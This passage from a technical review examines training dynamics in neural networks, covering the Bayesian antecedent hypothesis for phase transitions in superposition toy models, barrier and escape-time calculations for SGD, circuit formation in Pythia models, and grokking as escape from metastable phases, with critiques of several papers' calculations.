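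The posterior sampler provides some indirect evidence of a barrier. At 1,000 examples, every chain visited more than one phase. At 4,000 examples, most chains began in the 5⁺-gon phase and rarely left it, and only one of them reached the 6-gon. The share of 6-gon samples mostly reflected how many chains started there. Chen and colleagues treat this as a failure of the sampler and exclude such large sample sizes from their results. A ridge in the loss would also cause this, because a ridge of fixed height lowers the log posterior four times as much when there are four times as many examples.

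SGD probably had a much lower effective temperature than either sampler. By the noise formula of Mori and colleagues, described earlier, the effective temperature near a minimum is about the learning rate times the loss divided by the batch size. For the 5-gon this is 0.005 × 0.0687 / 20, or about 1/58,000, which corresponds to a posterior on at least 58,000 examples. If the sampler has trouble leaving a phase at 4,000 examples, it isn't surprising that SGD did not leave. The comparison is rough because the sampler moves through weight space differently and the noise formula is an approximation.

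The structure of the 5-gon suggests a more specific obstacle. Suppose the ignored feature has a short arrow and a bias well below zero, so that its output is zero for every input and it has no effect on the other outputs. Every training example then gives a gradient of exactly zero for that arrow and bias, so neither the slope of the loss nor the noise from batches moves them. The arrow has to grow for the network to become a 6-gon, but the other weights would have to fluctuate a long way before the arrow had a nonzero gradient again. This follows from the formula for the network, but it can't be true of every run, because some runs reached the 5⁺-gon, where the same bias is positive. Restarting training from the 5-gon with different values of the ignored arrow and bias, and counting how many runs reach the 6-gon, would test this directly.

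### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues hypothesize that if training moves from phase A to phase B, the posterior's preference also changes from A to B at some sample size. They call this change the Bayesian antecedent of the move in training. The hypothesis doesn't say that training follows every Bayesian transition, so the missing move to the 6-gon in training does not contradict it.

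Since B has the lower loss, a crossing generally requires B to have the higher LLC, so the hypothesis predicts that complexity rises roughly whenever loss drops. It also predicts that, when the constants are equal and the transitions happen in the same order in training as in the posterior, each transition reduces the loss by less per unit of added LLC than the one before. The move from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon reduces it by about 0.018 per unit, and the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon by about 0.005, which fits this prediction.

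With constants included, the analysis supports an antecedent for all but two of the observed transitions, and it was inconclusive for those two. Both go from a 4-gon with three corners switched off to one with two switched off. The estimated LLC rises by only about 0.2 in one and 0.07 in the other, while the estimates have standard deviations between 0.8 and 1.0. The predicted crossings are also at small sample sizes, where the expansion is least reliable.

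To refute the hypothesis, someone would need to find a transition in training for which the posterior never changes its preference. Daniel Murfet, a co-author of the paper, says that at large sample sizes the only real obstruction to such a change is an LLC that fails to rise. The clearest counterexample would therefore be a transition that lowers both the loss and the LLC, with constants that don't favour the starting phase. Murfet adds that researchers can estimate a rise in the LLC, but that it is hard to prove outside toy systems.

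The hypothesis is fairly easy to satisfy, because runs that begin in simple solutions and go downhill in loss will usually find more complex ones, whatever the relation between SGD and the posterior. It also leaves open the sample size at which the antecedent occurs, which matters for the move from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon. From the values in the table, the posterior's preference between those two changes at about 1,590 examples, but the training runs had only 1,000. At 1,000, the posterior still favoured the 5-gon by about 30 to 1, and including the missing half makes the odds more lopsided. SGD therefore moved to a phase with lower loss but higher free energy. The 6-gon has also overtaken both phases long before 1,590, so the antecedent is a swap between two phases that hold almost none of the posterior. Chen and colleagues count this as a local transition, which their hypothesis allows,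 but it means that a transition can have an antecedent without the posterior ever having moved between the same phases in any useful sense.

### Later work

Later studies of superposition have mostly examined which arrangements are possible or stable. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) gives a theory of why features in the toy model settle into tight frames, which are evenly balanced arrangements that include regular polygons. If the network uses its full capacity, these arrangements emerge as stable fixed points of gradient flow, the continuous version of gradient descent. Stability explains why training stays in a polygon once it gets there, but several polygons can be stable at once, so stability doesn't determine which one the posterior prefers. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that known geometric bounds limit which arrangements can exist but don't predict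 which one training produces, and that the arrangements change with the loss function and with correlations in the data.

Trapping in different polygons might also matter less in large models. In *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), training a much larger toy model for longer did not change the results, and the final loss barely varied across ten random seeds at the settings the researchers repeated. Every run could still be trapped at about the same loss for the same kinetic reason, though, and checking this would require sampling the posterior.

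*Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to connect SGD's dynamics directly to the posterior by modeling the late stage of SGD as diffusion through a porous space, with the learning coefficient describing the pores. It reports experiments that agree with this model. If the model is right, the geometry that sets the posterior's preference also affects how fast SGD moves. SGD might still not reach the phase the posterior prefers, because diffusion through a porous space can be very slow.

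The closest extension of the original experiment is in reinforcement learning. Elliott and colleagues trained a network to steer a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. In some episodes the cheese was always in the top-left corner, and in the rest it was placed at random. Many runs went through three phases. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner and took the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. Across 25 runs at one setting, the average estimated LLC rose from 28 to 126 to 329 while regret fell, the same pattern as in the polygons.

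Whether a run visited the middle phase depended on the training setup. When the cheese was in a random place in 60% or 70% of episodes and the discount factor (the weight that the agent gives to later rewards) was 0.99, every run went directly from the first phase to the last. With 70% and a discount factor of 0.98, only some runs skipped the middle phase. The posterior may never favour the skipped phase in that setup, or it may pass through the phase while SGD misses it. The LLC estimates can't distinguish these cases.

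## What holds training in a worse solution, and how long does escape take?

The obstacle that kept SGD out of the 6-gon has not been identified. A simpler network, with three linear layers and weight decay, can get stuck at zero output while a much better solution exists, and the height of the obstacle there can be calculated in a few lines of algebra.

### One barrier, calculated

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no nonlinear step in between. Take a single mode, meaning one direction in the input that should map to one direction in the output with strength η. Along that mode each layer acts as a single number, and the network's actual strength s is the product of the three. Weight decay adds β/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, and over time it makes the three weights equal in size. Each weight is then s^(1/3), the penalty comes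 to (3β/2)·s^(2/3), and the loss is

V(s) = ½(s − η)² + (3β/2)·s^(2/3)

For very small s, the penalty rises as s^(2/3) while the error falls only in proportion to s. The penalty therefore wins close to zero, and s = 0 is a local minimum for every positive β. Any other minimum must have zero slope, which requires

β = s^(1/3)·(η − s)

The right-hand side is zero at s = 0 and s = η, and peaks at s = η/4, where it equals 3(η/4)^(4/3). If β is above that value, zero is the only minimum. Below it, the equation has two solutions. The smaller is the top of the barrier, and the larger is the learned solution. Setting V(s) = V(0) and substituting for β gives s = η/2, so the two minima have equal loss at β = (η/2)^(4/3), and the learned solution has lower loss for any smaller β. For η = 0.8, the learned solution exists below β = 0.351 and has the lower loss below β = 0.295.

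| β | Loss of learned solution minus loss of zero solution | Barrier out of zero | Barrier out of learned solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −0.282 | 0.00002 | 0.282 |
| 0.2 | −0.087 | 0.006 | 0.094 |
| 0.295 | 0 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| 0.32 | +0.020 | 0.028 | 0.009 |

At β = 0.2, gradient descent without noise goes to zero from any start where the three equal weights are below about 0.255. If the penalty counts as part of the loss, the loss at zero is 0.087 higher than at the other minimum, a difference of 87 units of free energy at 1,000 examples. Both minima are locally quadratic in the three weights, so their LLCs are equal and no other term is large enough to offset the gap. The posterior therefore has essentially no mass near zero, but a barrier of 0.006 is enough to keep a noiseless run there.

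The same algebra produces hysteresis. A network trained at a small β keeps its learned solution as β is slowly raised past 0.295, where the zero solution becomes the better one, and loses it only at 0.351, the spinodal. When β is lowered again, the barrier around zero shrinks roughly as β³/(2η²) but disappears only when β reaches zero, so a noiseless network that has collapsed never recovers while any weight decay remains.

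### Weight decay and depth

The barrier depends on the network's depth, as Ziyin and Ueda (2022) prove for linear networks in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. In a simplified version of their argument, b is the typical size of a weight and D is the number of hidden layers. The part of the loss that learning reduces falls as b^(D+1), and the penalty rises as b². With no hidden layer, the minimum moves smoothly as the penalty strength β grows. With one hidden layer, both terms are quadratic near zero, so zero is either the lowest point or not a minimum at all, and the learned solution shrinks continuously to zero as β grows. With two or more hidden layers, the penalty has the lower power of b and is larger near zero, so zero is always a local minimum. The best solution then changes abruptly at some β, which physicists call a first-order transition.

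They also prove that at any finite depth the lowest achievable loss, penalty included, changes continuously with β. So if the loss that training reaches jumps as β changes, training was not at the lowest minimum on at least one side of the jump.

Ziyin and Ueda started networks at the origin and trained them by gradient descent with added Gaussian noise. The loss fell steadily in networks with one hidden layer, but in deeper networks it first rose slowly and then dropped sharply, as one would expect if noise had pushed the weights over a barrier in the loss. Before the drop, b grew as the square root of time, which is how a randomly moving particle spreads. Because they added the noise themselves, the experiment doesn't show whether the noise from SGD's batches can also push the weights over the barrier.

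Ersoy and Wiesner (2025), in *Geometry of Learning*, found the predicted difference between shallow and deep networks by raising β in small steps and starting each run from the previous run's weights. With one hidden layer, the error rose smoothly. With two, both the error and the weights' distance from the origin jumped. A task with two outputs gave two jumps instead of one, and a network that classified handwritten digits showed five transitions. The sweeps started from the learned solution and only raised β, so they traced one side of the hysteresis loop. Tracing the other side would require lowering β again, starting from the collapsed network.

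### Does batch noise carry a network over the barrier?

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, tested escape from both sides of such a loop's lower branch, using networks that had learned one of two modes and networks that had learned neither. Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalising. Their network has three linear layers and two modes, of strength 0.9 and 0.8. They trained it on 512 examples with a learning rate of 0.08, batches of 64 and β = 0.32, and repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

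From random weights, the network learned both modes in about 10 epochs, or passes through the data. A second group of runs started from a network trained at β = 0.361, just past the point where the weaker mode collapses. These runs began with only the stronger mode and abruptly learned the other after about 5,500 epochs. A third group started from a network trained at β = 0.43, which had lost both modes. These runs took more than 7,000 epochs to learn the first mode and more than 10,000 in total to learn both.

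They then measured how escape time depends on noise. If SGD noise acts as a temperature proportional to learning rate over batch size, then under the Arrhenius law the logarithm of the escape time should increase linearly with batch size divided by learning rate. Escape times at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005 fit a line with R² = 0.991, and its slope implied a barrier of 0.15 ± 0.05. They calculated a barrier of 0.003 for the lowest path out of the trap, and attributed the fifty-fold difference to the network's other directions, of which they count 170 in total.

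The loss that Ersoy and Wiesner print has a penalty of (β/2)·s^(2/3), a third of what their condition for a minimum requires. This looks like an error in the printed formula, since their later expression for the barrier includes the missing factor of three. The collapses in their sweep also came at β = 0.36 and 0.42, close to the 0.351 and 0.411 that the condition predicts.

The value of β matters more. It is 0.32 in the text and the description of the set-up, but 0.03 in the caption of the figure showing the escapes. At 0.32, by the paper's equation, the network without the weaker mode has a loss 0.02 lower than the network that has learned it. The runs would then have escaped from the better solution into the worse one, the reverse of the paper's account. Sampling error might change this in some cases, because 512 examples determine a mode's strength only to within about 0.06, and a strength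 slightly above 0.85 would give the learned solution the lower loss. At 0.03 the learned solution is clearly better, but the barrier is only 0.00002, too small to be much of a trap.

Ersoy and Wiesner also miscalculate the barrier. They put its top at s = 0.41, which does not solve their equation. The solution at β = 0.32 is s = 0.093, where the barrier is 0.028. The fitted value is therefore about five times too large, not fifty.

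Their explanation for the excess does not work either. The shape of the landscape in the other directions multiplies the escape time by a constant, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope, and they read the barrier from the slope. The effect also has the wrong sign, because a pass broader than the starting valley shortens the wait. The discrepancy more likely comes from the conversion from learning rate to temperature. They estimated it from the trace of the gradient covariance, which adds up the noise in all directions. If they used the whole trace, they overstated the temperature along the escape path, and therefore the barrier.

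Even the straight-line fit, with R² = 0.991, is weaker evidence than it looks. Halving the learning rate halves the distance training moves in each step, so escape takes longer even if noise plays no part. If escape time were proportional to one over the learning rate, the same five learning rates would still give a line with R² of about 0.91. The actual fit is better, but five points make it hard to tell the two explanations apart.

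Even so, training time depended on the starting point. With the same data and settings, the network learned both modes in either 10 epochs or thousands, depending on where it began. The algebra predicts a trap at zero, and the delays are consistent with one. The height of the barrier and whether batch noise carried the network over it remain unsettled.

Another reason to doubt that batch noise drives escape is that it is weakest inside the trap. In a linear network, the gradient of each weight contains the product of the weights in the other layers, so batch noise along an unlearned mode shrinks towards zero as the weights do. This is why some theory predicts that training can jump from more learned modes to fewer, but not back.

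### The escape law for SGD

The Arrhenius law assumes noise of constant strength, but Mori and colleagues showed that SGD's noise near a minimum of a squared-error loss grows with the loss.

Consider one direction with curvature h, learning rate r and batch size B. In the continuous approximation, the noise acts like a temperature T = r·h·L/B, which rises as the run climbs. For constant T, the exponent in the waiting time is the height of the barrier divided by T. With a changing T, each small rise dL has to be divided by the temperature at that height, and the pieces add up to

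∫ dL/T = (B/(r·h)) · log(L_top / L_bottom)

The escape time is therefore proportional to (L_top/L_bottom)^(B/(r·h)). With B = 32, r = 0.1 and h = 10, the exponent is 32. A barrier that raises the loss from 0.1 to 0.2 then multiplies the escape time by about 4 billion, while a barrier of the same height from 1.0 to 1.1 multiplies it by about 21. A valley whose loss is close to zero is almost impossible to leave, even if its walls are low. Valleys with a larger h are sharper and easier to leave, which is one explanation for why SGD tends to end in flat regions.

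*Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) treats the Arrhenius law as an idealisation that breaks down for SGD on squared error, and presents the result of Mori and colleagues as the replacement. The review describes this result as a power law in the learning rate, but the calculation above shows that the power law is in the ratio of losses. The learning rate appears in the exponent, much as it does in the Arrhenius law.

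A plot of log escape time against the ratio of batch size to learning rate is therefore nearly straight under either law. Ersoy and Wiesner note that the correction keeps their line straight, but this also means that its straightness can't be used to distinguish the two laws. Under the second law, the slope is the logarithm of a loss ratio, divided by a curvature, rather than the height of a barrier.

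Neither law is well established for large networks, because both rely on small learning rates and the noise formula behind the second holds for squared error. Some researchers have reported that gradient noise has heavy tails, meaning that very large fluctuations occasionally occur. In that case, a run can leave a valley in a single jump, and the waiting time depends mainly on the valley's width. Huang and Deng report that others attribute the heavy tails to noise whose strength varies from place to place or, in language models, to the uneven frequency of words.

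### Barriers and saddles

If we set β to zero in the one-mode model, the barrier disappears and the origin becomes a saddle, from which the loss falls if all three weights grow together. While small, each weight w grows at the rate η·w², so escape from a start at w₀ takes about 1/(η·w₀) time units. With η = 0.8 and w₀ = 0.001, that is 1,250 time units. Starting a thousand times closer to the origin increases it to 1.25 million. The two-layer saddle described earlier took only 7 and 14 time units from the same two starts, so the extra layer makes escape much slower. Training still escapes without noise, as it does from any saddle.

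Adding a tiny weight decay restores the barrier in principle, but the barrier has no practical effect. Ersoy and Wiesner's fourth experiment illustrates this, although they interpret it as escape by noise. They took a network that had learned only the stronger mode and trained it on 25 examples, with β = 0.0025 and a learning rate of 0.1. The training and test errors levelled off, with the test error higher. After about 1,500 epochs, the test error fell sharply towards the training error, which looks like grokking.

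The batch size was 64, however, so each batch would hold all 25 examples, and there was no batch noise unless the code drew examples with replacement. The barrier at that β is only about 0.00000001 high, and three equal weights slightly above 0.003 are beyond it. A calculation without noise gives a wait of about 1,500 epochs if the leftover weights of the weaker mode started near 0.01. The delay could therefore be a slow departure from a point very close to a saddle.

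Researchers have long suspected that saddles delay training in large networks more than barriers do. Huang and Deng review arguments, borrowed from the physics of disordered magnets, that poor local minima become exponentially rare as the number of weights grows, but those arguments rely on assumptions that nobody has verified for practical networks. Linear networks trained on squared error without a penalty provably have no poor local minima, so the barrier in the one-mode model comes from weight decay.

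The loss often rises along the straight line between two trained networks but stays low along a curved path, so a rise on the straight line doesn't show that a barrier separates them. One theorem shows that in wide enough networks with piecewise-linear units, all the weight settings with training loss below any given value form a single connected region. A training run in such a network can still be stuck for practical purposes, because almost no random step finds the path that avoids the barrier.

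### Circuits that need several parts at once

Such an obstacle is called an entropic barrier. *The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026), an unreviewed preprint by an independent researcher, argues that these barriers control when language models acquire new abilities. It studies circuits, sets of components that together carry out one task. Most of these components are attention heads, the parts of a language model that look back at earlier words and copy information from them.

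Suppose that a circuit needs K parts, that each falls into place by chance with probability p in any one attempt, and that having some but not all of them earns no reduction in loss. The chance that all of them fall into place together is p^K, which can be written e^(−bK) with b = −log p. Dong builds this into a rate of circuit formation modelled on nucleation:

J = N · ν · σ(c) · e^(−bK) − D

N is the number of places in the network where the circuit could form, and ν is the frequency of attempts to form it. The drive σ(c) depends on c, the share of the training data that requires the circuit, and D is the rate at which partial or complete circuits break up.

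Dong tested the exponential term on small networks that had to report whether K particular bits contained an odd number of ones. Knowing only some of those bits doesn't help, so the task gives no partial credit by construction. Some networks had already learned part of the circuit. When three parts were missing, the median wait was 4,550 steps for a three-part circuit, 6,225 for a four-part circuit and 5,412 for a five-part circuit. The wait therefore seems to depend on the missing parts rather than the circuit's total size, although the uncertainty intervals are wide enough to hide a moderate trend. In a second task, the waits of 60 runs were nearly identical when formation was easy. When formation was hard, the waits almost followed the exponential distribution expected for escape from a trap.

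That second task also produced an accidental case of kinetic control. The network had to add up K earlier tokens (symbols in the sequence), but it could combine two neighbouring sums into a shortcut that needed only two tokens, whatever K was. Dong scored the networks on positions where the shortcut gives a wrong answer. The network had learned the true sum with K = 2 but the shortcut with K = 3 and K = 4, where its accuracy on those positions was 6% and 1.5%, against 1.6% for guessing. The median time to learn was 300 steps for K = 2, 1,738 for K = 3, and between 938 and 1,175 for K = 4, 5 and 6, since the shortcut does not get harder as K grows.

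The true sum has the lower error because it is right at every scored position. The networks learned the shortcut because it was quicker to find. Dong first suspected a metastable partial sum, as in Ostwald's rule, but none of eight runs showed one. Dong also withdrew an estimate of b that relied on these runs.

### The rate law in Pythia models

The evidence from real language models is less direct. Dong used Pythia, a family of open models with checkpoints saved throughout training, in sizes up to about a billion weights. In one test, Dong switched off single attention heads in three models at several points in training and measured the effect on seven abilities, including copying and counting. In the 32 cases where at least two heads were necessary, switching off one of them left a median of 17% of the ability. If the heads had contributed separately, 50% to 83% should have remained. Switching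 off a random head made no difference.

The test's design favours Dong's account because it counted a head as part of the circuit only if removing it destroyed most of the ability. A large drop was therefore likely however the circuit formed. The test also examined only the finished circuit, which can need all its heads to work even if each one gave some benefit as it formed.

A second test used induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by finding the earlier occurrence of the current token and copying what came after it. They depend on another head that attends to the previous token. In five Pythia models, the induction head appeared at about 1.24 times the training step of the previous-token head. Dong fixed that ratio and used it to predict when the induction head would appear in six other models, with a median error of 5%. Five of the six are versions of Pythia trained on a de-duplicated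 copy of the same data, so they are not very independent tests. The sixth, OLMo-1B, is from a different family and had a ratio of 1.244.

The ratio weakens the case for a barrier because it implies that each extra part multiplies the waiting time by about 1.25, compared with at least 11 in the odd-or-even task. Dong accepts that real circuits do not form through blind search, and proposes that most parts are useful by themselves and form early, leaving a small joint step at the end. If so, Pythia has a low combinatorial barrier that delays induction heads by a quarter of the time they would otherwise have taken.

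Dong also fitted each factor of the rate law separately, then used the fits to make predictions for three untested combinations of conditions. The predictions were off by 8.4%, 1.3% and 112%, and the third combination was close to the smallest share of data at which the circuit forms.

### Does SGD have a temperature?

Dong then asked whether any ordinary training setting acts as a temperature in the strict sense. The criterion comes from the fluctuation-dissipation relation in physics, which ties the random kicks a system receives to the friction that damps them. This requires noise that is equally strong in every direction and does not depend on the current values of the weights.

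Batch noise, learning rate, batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), weight decay and combinations of these all failed. Batch noise differed by a factor of 2.5 between networks that had formed the circuit and networks still waiting, and dropout noise differed by a factor of 72. A higher learning rate makes training move faster, and after correcting for this, Dong found no sign that it helped a network over a barrier.

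This directly contradicts Ersoy and Wiesner, who treat the learning rate as a temperature. The experiments differ in nearly every respect, since Ersoy and Wiesner used a small linear network and plain SGD, while Dong used transformers (the architecture of language models) and AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step. Ersoy and Wiesner varied only the learning rate, and varying the batch size instead would address the disagreement more directly. Dong's criterion is also strict, and noise that fails it may still help a network escape, at a rate the Arrhenius law does not describe.

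Dong next added noise that meets the criterion, a small Gaussian change to every weight at every step. If noise helps a network over a barrier but also damages finished circuits, circuits should form fastest at some intermediate strength. For two-part circuits, no strength sped up formation. Three-part circuits formed fastest at a temperature of about 0.003, and the optimum was 23% to 41% deep. Dong describes this task with the same word as the summing task, in which networks with K = 3 learned the two-part shortcut. If it was the same task, the optimum is for forming the shortcut rather than a three-part circuit.

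Stronger noise destroyed circuits in a consistent order. In Pythia models, the head that attends to the previous token survived five to six times as much noise as the induction head that depends on it. At a temperature of 0.001, the induction head was lost but the previous-token head remained. None of the networks recovered in 16 attempts after the noise was removed, because it had inflated their attention weights by a factor of 5 to 24. All six recovered when Dong also scaled those weights back to a normal size. Noise strong enough to free a network can therefore leave it in a different bad state.

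### Data that arrive too late

The share of useful data, c, also has a threshold. Dong continued training a 70-million-weight Pythia model on plain text mixed with repeated passages, which induction heads help predict. The heads formed in none of 12 runs when repeated passages made up 26% or less of the data, and in four of five runs at 28%. Larger batches did not help, even with eight times as many tokens.

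In the small networks, circuits that had already formed broke up when their share of the data dropped far enough. Of eight circuits, all survived at 2%, five at 0.5%, two at 0.1% and none at zero. Below the threshold, a circuit is no longer locally stable, just as the learned solution of the one-mode model is unstable above β = 0.351, so training longer cannot help.

The network can also lose the ability to form a circuit even though the data still favour it. Dong trained the 70-million-weight model on plain text, then switched to the mixture with repeated passages. With no delay, induction heads formed after about 506 steps. After 600 or 1,200 steps of plain text, they took about 1,110. After 3,600 steps, they did not form within 4,400 further steps. Models that started from random weights showed the same pattern, with a deadline near 3,000 steps. The deadline was later for larger models,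 beyond 6,000 steps at 160 million weights and beyond 8,000 at 410 million.

The validation loss (the loss on text kept out of training) fell smoothly from 5.46 to 1.63 while the model lost this ability, so the usual way of monitoring training gave no warning. Dong's explanation is that the heads had settled into the patterns of plain text, which reduces N, the number of places where the circuit could form.

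An intervention by Dong supports this. Dong reset only the weights that determine which tokens each head attends to, and induction heads then formed in six of six models. They formed in none of six after a reset of the weights that determine what the heads copy, the same as with no reset.

The chance of escape at each step falls as training continues, whereas a barrier of fixed height would keep it constant. This is closer to a glass that stiffens with age, so any estimate of escape time should include how long the network has already trained. A network that never escapes on one mixture may still escape on another. A model past its deadline failed to form induction heads when repeated passages made up between 60% and 69% of the mixture, but formed them in both runs at 72% or more. All of these experiments used few runs and artificial mixtures. Ordinary training text contains enough repetition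 for induction heads to form early, so the deadline has so far appeared only in experiments that withheld repetition.

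## Is delayed generalisation an escape from a metastable phase?

The best-known delay in training is grokking, in which a network fits its training data early and generalises only much later. Alethea Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic. In modular addition, the network receives two whole numbers a and b below a prime p and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. With p = 113 there are 12,769 possible pairs, some used for training and the rest for testing. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomly picked run in which training accuracy was perfect by step 200, but the test loss only began to fall at about step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. Power and colleagues found that the delay grows faster than exponentially as the training set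 shrinks.

A network can reach perfect training accuracy by memorising the answers or by learning the rule. Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a trained transformer adds two numbers a and b modulo p. It turns each number into an angle, adds the two angles, and scores each candidate answer c by summing terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p) for a few whole numbers k. Every term equals 1 at the right answer, and at a wrong answer at least some are usually much smaller.

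The memorising solution is a metastable phase if the posterior favours the generalising solution at the same number of examples and the memorising solution is locally stable, so that the network can't leave it just by moving downhill. Experiments support the first condition fairly well. They mostly count against the second, though runs with barely enough data may be an exception.

### Training a generalising network on less data

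Once every training answer is right, a network can still lower its cross-entropy loss by making its outputs larger and therefore more confident. Larger outputs need larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a solution efficient if it produces large outputs from small weights. A memorising network must store every example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the generalising algorithm does not. At some critical dataset size the two are equally efficient, and above it weight decay favours generalising. In the free energy, this preference appears in the term that grows linearly with n.

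Experiments on one-layer transformers tested both halves of the argument. Networks trained on random labels, which they can only memorise, needed larger weights to produce the same output as the dataset grew, while networks that had learned the trigonometric algorithm did not.

The theory also predicts that grokking can be reversed, an effect Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs, then continued training on a small subset. If the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other pairs fell from near-perfect to near zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The fall happened at the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as they had predicted. They saw ungrokking in several other arithmetic tasks too.

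This result shows a preference and not only a delay. The subset contained only pairs that the network already answered correctly, so the network could have kept the generalising solution without losing accuracy. It would have done so if that solution were only hard to find. The experiment doesn't fully settle where the preference comes from, because memorising solutions also become more numerous as the data shrink. The preference is also that of AdamW with weight decay, and may not be that of the posterior, which nobody sampled for these networks.

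Networks that started from the generalising solution and continued training on 800 to 1,000 examples ended with a test accuracy of about 0.7. A network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues also found that, at small dataset sizes, the generalising start ended at a lower training loss in every comparison, so the runs from random weights had stopped in a worse solution. This looks like hysteresis, but they suspect that many of the runs from random weights were too short and would have generalised with more training.

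### Comparing the complexity of the two solutions

Cullen and colleagues rank the solutions by their LLCs. Their network has K hidden units, each of which squares its input, and it takes 2p inputs and gives p outputs. Each hidden unit has 3p weights. Doubling its input weights and dividing its output weights by four changes nothing, so only 3p − 1 directions count per unit. For a generalising solution that uses every unit in a different way, and when K is not too large, the LLC is

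λ = K(3p − 1)/2

For the memorising solution, they assume that the hidden weights stay frozen at their random starting values and only the output weights learn. This follows the view of grokking as a passage from the lazy regime to feature learning. For K larger than 2p − 1 but much smaller than p², the result is

p(2p − 1)/2 ≤ λ ≤ pK/2

In the paper's main experiment, p = 53 and K = 1,024, so the formulas give an LLC of 80,896 for the generalising solution and between about 2,800 and 27,100 for the memorising one. Taken at face value, they imply that the memorising solution is simpler, the reverse of the paper's conclusion. Other settings give the same ranking, because the generalising LLC, K(3p − 1)/2, is always almost three times the upper bound on the memorising LLC, pK/2.

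With all 1,024 units distinct, the formulas give the generalising solution a higher LLC than the memorising one, but this may not hold in trained networks, for two reasons. First, the memorising formula ignores the hidden weights, which can change in the real network, so the two values don't measure the same thing. Second, Cullen and colleagues point out that a solution with fewer distinct units has a lower LLC, because the number of distinct units replaces K in the generalising formula. They present that formula as a reference value that trained networks may fall below. At most 343 units could be distinct for the generalising LLC to fall below the upper memorising bound, and at most 35 for it to fall below the lower bound.

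The support for their ranking therefore comes from measurement. They trained networks from 100 random seeds and estimated the LLC from the training data alone. It rose to a peak while the networks were memorising, then fell as validation accuracy improved, and kept falling to a plateau. The total curvature of the loss followed a similar path until the networks had generalised, then began to rise, so the two measures are not interchangeable. The final LLC also grew in proportion to p and to K, as the formula predicts, although this would also happen if a fixed fraction of the units were distinct. Changing the sampler's settings altered the estimates by orders of magnitude, so the curves show whether the LLC rose or fell but can't confirm the values in the formulas.

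According to Cullen and colleagues, the generalising solution has the lower free energy throughout the plateau, and the optimiser determines when the network reaches it. They don't treat training time as a stand-in for sample size.

### A first-order transition in two-layer networks

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, find a barrier in the posterior itself. They trained networks to equilibrium using gradient descent with weight decay and added Gaussian noise, so the final weights are samples from the posterior. The "grokking" in their title refers to a change in those samples as the number of examples, the noise or the network's width varies.

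In their first model, a teacher with a single weight vector w* generates the targets. The target for an input x is w*·x plus a small cubic function of w*·x. The student has N hidden units, each with its own weight vector w. The order parameter, meaning the quantity whose value distinguishes the phases, is the overlap Φ = w·w* of one hidden unit with the teacher. In the limit of large networks, its negative log probability is

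d · [Φ²/(2σ_w²) − u·G(Φ)]

where d is the number of inputs, σ_w² sets the size of the weights under the prior, and G is the gain in fit from alignment with the teacher. The factor u grows with the square of the number of examples and shrinks as the noise increases.

Entropy enters through the first term. In a space of many dimensions, almost all vectors are nearly perpendicular to any given direction, so far more weight vectors have almost no overlap with the teacher than match it. With the paper's values of d = 150 and σ_w² = 0.5, an overlap of 1 is e¹⁵⁰ times less likely under the prior than an overlap of 0, and the gain in fit has to make up for this difference.

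When u is small, the most probable overlap Φ is zero. At u ≈ 30.2, for one size of the cubic term, overlaps near Φ = ±1 become equally probable, while values between these and zero are less probable, so the transition is first-order. Rubin and colleagues tested the prediction on ensembles of 200 networks with 3,000 examples. An infinitely wide network would need about 500,000 to learn the cubic part of the target. As they lowered the noise, the networks began to learn the cubic part near the predicted noise level, and the change was sharper in larger networks. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) applies this kind of size-scaling test to grokking.

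The units do not all switch together. When some align with the teacher, the remaining error shrinks, so the others gain less by aligning. Rubin and colleagues compare this mixed phase to a vapour that has partly condensed into droplets. Their second model learns modular addition, and each unit's order parameter is the strength of one wave pattern in its weights. They calculate that the mixed phase lies between noise variances of 0.227 and 0.175. Over that range the remaining error falls smoothly by 30%.

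This is good evidence for a first-order transition in the posterior, but the phase before the barrier is not a memorising solution. The theory for the first model averages over unlimited data, and the second model trains on every possible pair, so a network cannot fit the training set and fail on the rest in either calculation. Rubin and colleagues acknowledge that this approximation removes the gap between training and test performance, but report that the same kind of feature learning appears with finite datasets, where a gap exists. Their theory also does not predict how long a network takes to cross the barrier.

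### Measuring the entropy of a transformer

Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, looked for a barrier in a setting close to the original one. They used a one-layer transformer with p = 67 and half of the 4,489 pairs as training data. They define the entropy S as the logarithm of the volume of weight settings that have a given training loss and test accuracy. Reflecting walls kept the weights within the range that training normally reaches, because the volume would otherwise be infinite.

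Generalising and memorising networks are both far too rare for random sampling to find, so the study used Wang–Landau sampling. A simulated particle moves through weight space while the algorithm keeps a running estimate of the entropy S for each combination of loss and accuracy. Each visit to a combination raises its estimate, and a force pushes the particle away from combinations with high estimates. Once the visits even out, the estimate matches the true entropy up to a constant. For modular addition, this took about 60 million updates in each of eight parallel processes.

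An ordinary AdamW run traces an L on this map. Training loss falls first while test accuracy stays low, and then test accuracy rises at low training loss. Zhang and colleagues found no dip in entropy and no rise in loss along the second leg. At low training loss, the highest-entropy networks had high test accuracy, and the accuracy at which entropy was highest changed continuously as the loss fell. The same held for the harder task x² + y. The network never learned a third task, x³ + xy² + y, and the highest-entropy networks for that task didn't generalise either.

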